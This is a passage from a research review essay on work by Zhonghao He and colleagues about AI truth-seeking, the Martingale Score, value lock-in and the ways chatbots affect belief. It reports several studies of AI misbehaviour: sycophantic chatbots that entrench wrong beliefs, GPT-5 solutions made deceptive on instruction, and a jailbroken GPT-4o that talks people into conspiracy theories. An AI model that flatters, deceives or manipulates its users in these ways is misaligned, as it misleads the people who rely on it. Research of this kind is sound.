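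Related work gives some reason to expect the problem persists. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, find that long chains of thought from current models often contain logical gaps and unjustified leaps. *From Drift to Coherence* tests the martingale property without a judge by using multiple-choice questions, for which researchers can read the model's exact probability for each answer. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its beliefs drifted in the early rounds, which violates the property.

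*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* also supports testing reasoning without an answer key. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue that tests with known answers mix up whether a model's beliefs develop consistently with whether the model is good at the task.

He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective. The software described in *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* includes the martingale property among its measures and is meant to train models on the same signals it uses to evaluate them. There seem to be no published results from training on the Martingale Score alone. A model trained that way could reach a perfect score by never updating its beliefs, so a developer would also have to reward accuracy, which is only possible where someone knows the answers.

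### Honest AI and truth-seeking AI

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses an imaginary chatbot, LatGPT, trained on church texts in 1543, to explain how truth-seeking differs from honesty. A clergyman asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest LatGPT concludes that Copernicus is probably right but answers no, to avoid offending the clergyman. An honest one answers no because it believes the Pope, who disagrees with Copernicus. A truth-seeking one reasons that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's word, and answers that Copernicus may be right, depending on how well his theory predicts future observations.

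Qiu probably wrote this post. It belongs to the series *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, which grew out of an Anthropic fellowship project. According to the Foresight Institute, Qiu held such a fellowship. The post cites the Martingale Score paper, so it dates from 2025 or later. There is no sign that Zhonghao He was an author.

It defines truth-seeking by seven ways of failing at it:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
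- giving the acceptable answer instead of the one the evidence supports
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias, which the Martingale Score measures
- latent sycophancy, where a user's opinion distorts the reasoning itself
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to be wrong

An LLM judge measured the first three, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.595 on a set of hard conceptual questions. In the test for latent sycophancy, a user gave no reason for backing a false answer that was easier to justify than the true one. The models then became less likely to mention considerations on the other side. The attempt to measure vagueness failed.

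Consistency was measured by how well a separate model could predict one answer from the others. The resulting scores agreed surprisingly well with models' positions on LMArena, a public leaderboard. But LMArena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is an odd standard for truth-seeking.

Training a model to avoid one of these failures did not reliably help with the others, which suggests that truth-seeking is not a single ability. About half the time, training on one measure had no benefit or did harm when the model was tested on another, and no form of training improved forecasting accuracy in these tests. System prompts that improved forecasting also did not tend to improve paper review. A good Martingale Score is therefore weak evidence that a model is truth-seeking more broadly.

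Two methods worked well on narrower goals. Training directly on the Brier score improved forecasts. The other method rewards a model for mentioning the considerations that people raised, without penalising it for adding its own or for reaching a different conclusion. This made models better at thinking of considerations, though not obviously better at weighing them. However, using this method first and then training on the Brier score worked poorly.

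### Can a model improve by making its answers agree?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory, based on consistency, to explain why a model can become more accurate through methods such as debate, in which nobody tells it the right answers. Zhonghao He is the third of the paper's four authors.

They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole set. In their example, people choose a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. Thirty per cent have mayonnaise on both, and four other pairs get 17.5 per cent each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though more people have mustard on burgers (35 per cent) and ketchup on fries (35 per cent).

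When there are many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check. So the model answers every question once, then repeatedly picks one at random and answers it again, using its other answers as examples. Over enough rounds, this favours sets of answers that fit together. Debate is the same procedure with two "questions", the case for a claim and the case against it.

The main theorem concerns a learner that has N labelled examples and chooses the answers that best fit them, minus a penalty for answers that a "prior" model finds improbable. Write L for log₂(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The learner's accuracy is then at least roughly

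A − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) × (D + C)

Here A is the average accuracy of answers drawn from a reference distribution based on the true one, D measures how far the prior is from that reference distribution, and C does not depend on the prior. The guarantee is best when D is smallest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that developers should use a pretrained model as the prior, because it is the closest available approximation to the truth.

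The assumptions are strong. L must be far larger than the number of bits needed to describe all the answers. For 100 yes-or-no questions at about one bit each, L might have to be 1,000, and the guaranteed accuracy would then exceed zero only with over 2,000 labelled examples. By then the learner would almost certainly have seen the answer to every question.

The link between coherence and the penalty also assumes that the order in which a model sees its examples makes no difference, which is only approximately true of real models. In practice, people often maximise coherence alone, without labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this amounts to the same thing. They acknowledge that their proof concerns a worst-case lower bound and that they have not compared their method with its rivals.

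Their experiments are small but encouraging. A one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30 to 40 per cent on problems not used in the procedure. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4 per cent with a different set-up, so the procedure may be recovering ability the model already had.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues used a very small model to score GPT-5's solutions to advanced maths problems, some honest and some that GPT-5 had been told to make deceptive. The model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much more probable solutions to related problems were together than separately. It remains unclear whether this method would catch deception that arises without instruction.

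One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has already learned a lot from its training data, so a set of answers that contradicts that data will start with low coherence. They add that people came to see slavery as wrong partly because it contradicted the idea of universal rights. This reply works if the training data are mostly right. LatGPT's were not, and for a model trained on church texts, the most coherent view is that the Sun goes round the Earth. If everyone picked up the same error from chatbots and repeated it in their writing, the error would also be the most coherent view for a model trained on that writing.

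Maximising coherence can also raise the Martingale Score, because it exaggerates the prior's preferences. On a single yes-or-no question, doubling the weight on coherence turns a belief of 0.6 into about 0.69 and a belief of 0.4 into about 0.31, which gives a Martingale Score of roughly 0.9. By the December paper's standard this is extreme entrenchment, but by the January paper's account it may be how a model improves. Both can be right if the model's first answers were too cautious, but then the Martingale Score alone is not enough to distinguish a model that is correcting its caution from one that is becoming entrenched.

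## What does He want alignment to protect?

On his website, He uses the Greek word "arete" for the human excellence that he wants AI to serve. He thinks that achieving this and moral progress will require both well-designed social institutions and tools that help individuals exercise their own agency. He is mainly interested in machines that help people learn, think and deliberate. People develop arete by practicing it, so a machine that gave everyone the right opinions would not produce it. On this view, alignment should protect people's ability to discover that they are wrong.

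In his web CV, He lists three dangers under the heading "AI influence": value lock-in, knowledge collapse and value collapse. He thinks value collapse is as likely as model collapse because more and more public discussion passes through AI systems. He also thinks it would do more damage, but gives no figures for either judgement.

### Why satisfying people's preferences may not be enough

The website states this aim without arguing for it. The fullest argument comes from Qiu, in two funding applications from 2024 and in a paper called *ProgressGym*. Zhonghao He is not an author of any of them, though the argument fits his stated aims closely. It runs roughly as follows:

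1. Some values that most people hold today are mistaken, as the acceptance of slavery was.
2. Developers train AI systems on what people write and prefer today, so the systems learn these mistakes.
3. The systems repeat the mistaken values to users, who come to hold them more firmly.
4. Developers train the next systems on what those users write and prefer.
5. A system can therefore satisfy people's present preferences and still block moral progress.

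Suppose developers in a slave-owning colony in 1750 had trained a chatbot on the residents' writing and on the answers they preferred. A planter's son who has doubts about slavery asks it for advice. It gives him the usual justifications, because residents rated those answers highly. He drops the subject, and the next version is trained on a population with one fewer doubter.

The error here comes partly from whose preferences the developers collected. If they had also asked the enslaved people, they would have discovered it without any theory of moral progress. The argument is stronger for mistakes whose victims cannot give feedback, such as animals. Qiu argues similarly in *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in* that people are still confused about consciousness and the foundations of ethics, so any lock-in now would be premature.

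The first premise is hard to deny, since it would be odd if ours were the first society without a serious moral error. The second is only partly true, because training text includes dissenters as well as the majority. A model trained on everything written in the eighteenth century, for example, would have been trained on the abolitionists' writing too. Majority opinion is more likely to dominate during preference learning.

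To support the third premise, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's views. This doesn't show that models harden the views people already hold. The fourth premise describes the loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled in the lock-in paper, and there is little evidence that it operates in practice.

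Parents, schools and churches also pass on the values of their time, and abolition still happened. In the funding application, Qiu replies that AI may serve as writer, teacher, romantic partner and administrator all at once. That would matter if the systems in these roles had learned from the same feedback, because someone who doubted the values they passed on would have no other source to turn to.

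Qiu calls lock-in "likely and urgent" and potentially worse than extinction, but Qiu and Chugh write in *Operationalizing value lock-in from frontier AI systems* that estimates of its probability vary by more than a factor of ten. The claim that estimates vary this much is easier to defend, and it is why they proposed experiments on people before designing remedies.

### From the flow of ideas to new training goals

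*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (2025), by He, Qiu and five colleagues, considers more than the training loop. This position paper, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. For example, a chatbot produces information when it drafts an article, mediates it when it summarises the news, and receives it when it learns from what people type.

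He and colleagues argue that AI development contains hidden mechanisms of influence, which social dynamics amplify. They say the results could be dangerous, though early interventions may reverse them. AI's role as a mediator deserves particular attention, because a system that summarises the news can change what a reader believes through what it leaves out. A test that asks the system for its opinions would not detect this. Acting early makes sense if the lock-in model is right, because users in that model grow more confident each round, so the same correction achieves less the later it comes.

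Zhonghao He and Qiu also founded Prevail, which the Foresight Institute's *Computing Human Ideal Preference, Breaking AI Feedback Loops*, an announcement of a talk by Qiu, describes as an independent group working on "epistemic disempowerment". In early 2025, Prevail had three proposals for changing how developers train and judge language models:

- reward truth-seeking in RLHF, in place of the user's thumbs-up
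- use records of people changing their minds as ground truth
- judge a model by how well people perform with its help

The wider aim was AI that helps people pursue their own purposes and does not replace them. Experiments on how chatbots affect individual beliefs support the first and third proposals well but make the second look risky.

### What agreeable chatbots do to belief

A thumbs-up is a poor training signal if people like answers that mislead them, and they seem to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The participants also rated its answers as better and were more eager to use it again.

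Batista and Griffiths then tested whether a chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. They recruited 557 people online for a game in which an AI agent running on GPT-5.1-Chat showed sequences of three numbers that followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the first sequence was always 2-4-6, which also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

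Each participant played with one of five versions of the agent. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12 from the confirming version and 2-8-14 from the disconfirming one. Another version showed random even numbers whatever the participant guessed. The default version had no instructions for choosing examples, and the agreeable version had instructions to praise the participant's thinking.

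| Version of the agent | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not stated |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot's users became more confident, although 94 per cent of them were wrong. Most people in the random group were also wrong, but they rightly became much less confident.

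To explain the result, Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfect Bayesian would grow more confident without getting closer to the truth if they treated the chatbot's examples as a fair sample. Suppose 100 users each give a 60 per cent chance to "goes up by two" and a 40 per cent chance to "each number is larger than the last". Each tells the chatbot one guess, chosen with those probabilities, and the chatbot keeps supplying examples typical of that guess. About 60 users become nearly certain of the first rule and 40 of the second. The average belief in the first rule is still 60 per cent, and nobody has learned that the numbers must be even.

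Because the average has not moved, these users' beliefs have the martingale property, so He's own test, the Martingale Score, would not detect a problem. It would detect one only if users tended to mention their favourite guess more often than their own probabilities warranted.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming versions was not statistically significant, and the fivefold gap comes from an exploratory comparison, though the result was very clear (p < 0.001). In the random group, 16 per cent gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent in the confirming group. Even if a similar share of the random group had given up on the rule, counting them as failures would leave a discovery rate of about 25 per cent.

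It is also unclear whether sycophancy explains the default chatbot's poor result. The version told to praise people did no worse at helping them find the rule. The default chatbot may have picked typical examples such as 8-10-12, which happen to fit most people's first guess. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes without choosing among them. They also caution that we may learn little from a five-minute number game about political or social beliefs, which people hold more firmly.

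### Can AI correct false beliefs?

Qiu's funding application cites language models' success in talking conspiracy theorists out of their beliefs as a reason for hope. Later experiments show that models can also talk people into such beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and instructed the model to argue either for or against it. A jailbroken version, with its safety restrictions bypassed, raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it.

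This is a problem for Prevail's second proposal. A record that someone changed their mind does not show whether they moved towards the truth, so it cannot serve as ground truth by itself. It may even be harmful as a training signal, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that training models on whether they convinced users makes them more persuasive. Prevail would need to separate good changes of mind from bad ones, perhaps by keeping only those that moved people towards an answer someone could check.

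The third proposal avoids this difficulty where a right answer exists, and some evidence already suggests it can guide design. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compared debates between AI systems with advice from a single AI consultant as ways to help people judge disputed factual claims. Debate made people's judgements of COVID-19 claims more accurate, by up to 15.2 per cent among those who already held mainstream views, and it also helped with claims about climate change. People were less likely to abandon a correct belief after a debate. A developer who measured only how much users liked each format could easily have missed these benefits.

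### Who decides what counts as moral progress?

Moral questions come with no list of correct answers, so Qiu, Zhang and colleagues looked for one in history. They thank He in their paper, *ProgressGym*, for discussions before the project began, which is his only stated connection with it. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and retrained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the text from each of nine centuries. This gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They measured each model's values on 19 dimensions with a large set of moral questions.

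The framework sets three tasks for an AI system. In PG-Follow, it must keep up with people's values as they change over the centuries, and in PG-Predict it must anticipate how they will change next. PG-Coevolve adds the feedback loop by also training the stand-in for humanity on the AI system's answers. The researchers then check how close the stand-in's values come to those of later centuries.

They tried "lifelong" methods, which retrain the system on each century's preferences in turn, and "extrapolative" methods, which project the trend forward and train on the projection. Neither kind clearly did better. On PG-Coevolve, the best extrapolative run scored 38.96 and the best lifelong run scored 38.65. Both extrapolative runs that used RLHF failed because the training broke the system's ability to follow instructions.

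The simplest form of extrapolation did worse than the other methods, a result Qiu and colleagues call counterintuitive. But its printed formula just reuses the latest preferences, exactly as the lifelong method does, so either the formula contains a mistake or the gap between the two methods is noise. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

The stand-ins may also represent past values poorly. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the researchers trained it on any medieval text. The historical documents are almost entirely in English and come mostly from people who could write and publish, so they include little from the victims of past moral errors. Qiu and colleagues concede that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

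Better models would not solve the deeper problem, which is that the scoring in practice treats later values as better. PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve both give more weight to later centuries, even though Qiu and colleagues call their approach "strictly value-neutral" because they assume no direction of moral progress. If slavery had returned in the twentieth century, a system that anticipated this would have scored well. The data also end in 2022, so the benchmark rewards a system for arriving at roughly today's values, while the argument for progress alignment depends on those values being partly wrong.

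Qiu and colleagues suggest another route, in which AI systems help with moral philosophy and might contribute moral concepts that could not be extrapolated from trends in old texts. Qiu's funding application adds that AI could use Socratic questioning to prompt users to examine their own moral views. This is much closer to He's idea of machines that help people deliberate.

It also points to a different answer to who decides. In the talk for the Foresight Institute, Qiu proposed that AI should learn a person's "ideal preference", meaning the beliefs and preferences that would stay most stable after enough reflection and Socratic counter-argument. For example, someone may want money now but, on reflection, care about well-being. The standard is then the person's considered judgement rather than the developer's opinion.

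This answer is better than the one in *ProgressGym*, but stability is a strange goal when the fear is lock-in, since a fanatic's beliefs may also survive every counter-argument. The proposal works only if the counter-arguments are good and the person can take them in, and someone still has to choose the arguments.

DeliberationBench, the experiment that compared chatbots' effects with those of organised public deliberation, suggests a standard that does not depend on one person's reflection. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt observe in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that people across the political spectrum worry about chatbots changing political views. A chatbot's influence is at least easier to defend if it moves people in the same direction as a fair discussion among citizens would. Premise 1 is still a problem for this standard, because citizens in 1750 could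 have deliberated fairly among themselves and kept slavery.

### Is steering people towards the truth paternalistic?

Even a system with the right standard might treat its users like children. A common reply is that AI should improve how people reason and leave the conclusions to them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) takes this position. It recommends that designers have systems offer several options instead of one recommendation, make the help optional, and add some friction so that people engage with a question before they reach an answer. The way He writes about agency suggests that he would agree.

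The number game shows why this line is hard to maintain. The random version of the agent never told anyone what to conclude. Both it and the confirming version gave only true examples, but the choice of examples had a large effect on what people came to believe. A chatbot cannot avoid making such choices. The best available defence is probably to be open about how it chooses and to give users a way to ask for the evidence on the other side.

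Another objection is that diversity of opinion falls when people converge on a truth, just as it would under lock-in. In the number game, more people agreed on the correct rule after random examples, and nobody would call that a loss. The definition of lock-in partly answers this objection because it also requires that beliefs be very hard to change. People who agree but would change their minds given good evidence are not locked in. Measures of diversity cannot detect this difference, and there seems to be no published test that can do so for moral questions.

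### Three routes to worse thinking

By 2026, He's concern with feedback loops had become part of a broader account. He co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., June 2026) with 29 others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several of the people who ran the conspiracy experiments. The paper describes three main ways AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

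The first danger is persuasion and manipulation, which includes deliberate misuse and unintended effects such as sycophancy. Its size is uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies find that tailoring a message to the individual makes it about 3 percentage points more persuasive, while others find little or no effect.

The second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand over mental work to a machine and may lose the ability to do it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) extends the idea to beliefs, as when someone accepts a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. It separates "assisted" offloading, where the user works through reasons and comparisons the system provides, from "automated" offloading, where the user is much less involved. Assisted offloading is compatible with He's aims, but automated offloading would defeat them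 even if every belief it produced were true.

The evidence of lasting harm from offloading is still weak. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse at critical thinking. People who dislike thinking critically may use AI more, so only experiments and studies that follow people over time could show whether AI use weakens critical thinking.

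Feedback loops are the third route. Yang and colleagues state that loops between people and AI, and between AI systems, already make ideas more alike and may eventually fragment them. The experiments on writing and brainstorming support the claim that ideas are becoming more alike, at least for what people produce with AI's help.

Yang and colleagues expect the three mechanisms to strengthen one another. For example, a chatbot could persuade someone who has stopped checking its claims, and that person could then repeat what it said in text that trains the next model. Their remedies therefore range from the design of AI systems to the reform of institutions and incentives.

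They also think AI could improve human reasoning more than any earlier tool, but that this won't happen by default. *AI for epistemics* likewise argues that feedback loops could easily make people's thinking much better or much worse. It describes tools that could help by tracing where a claim came from and gathering the best arguments on each side, but suggests that most of the task may be motivating people to try to understand things accurately. Sycophancy makes that difficult, because a company whose chatbot challenges its users may lose them to one whose chatbot agrees with them.
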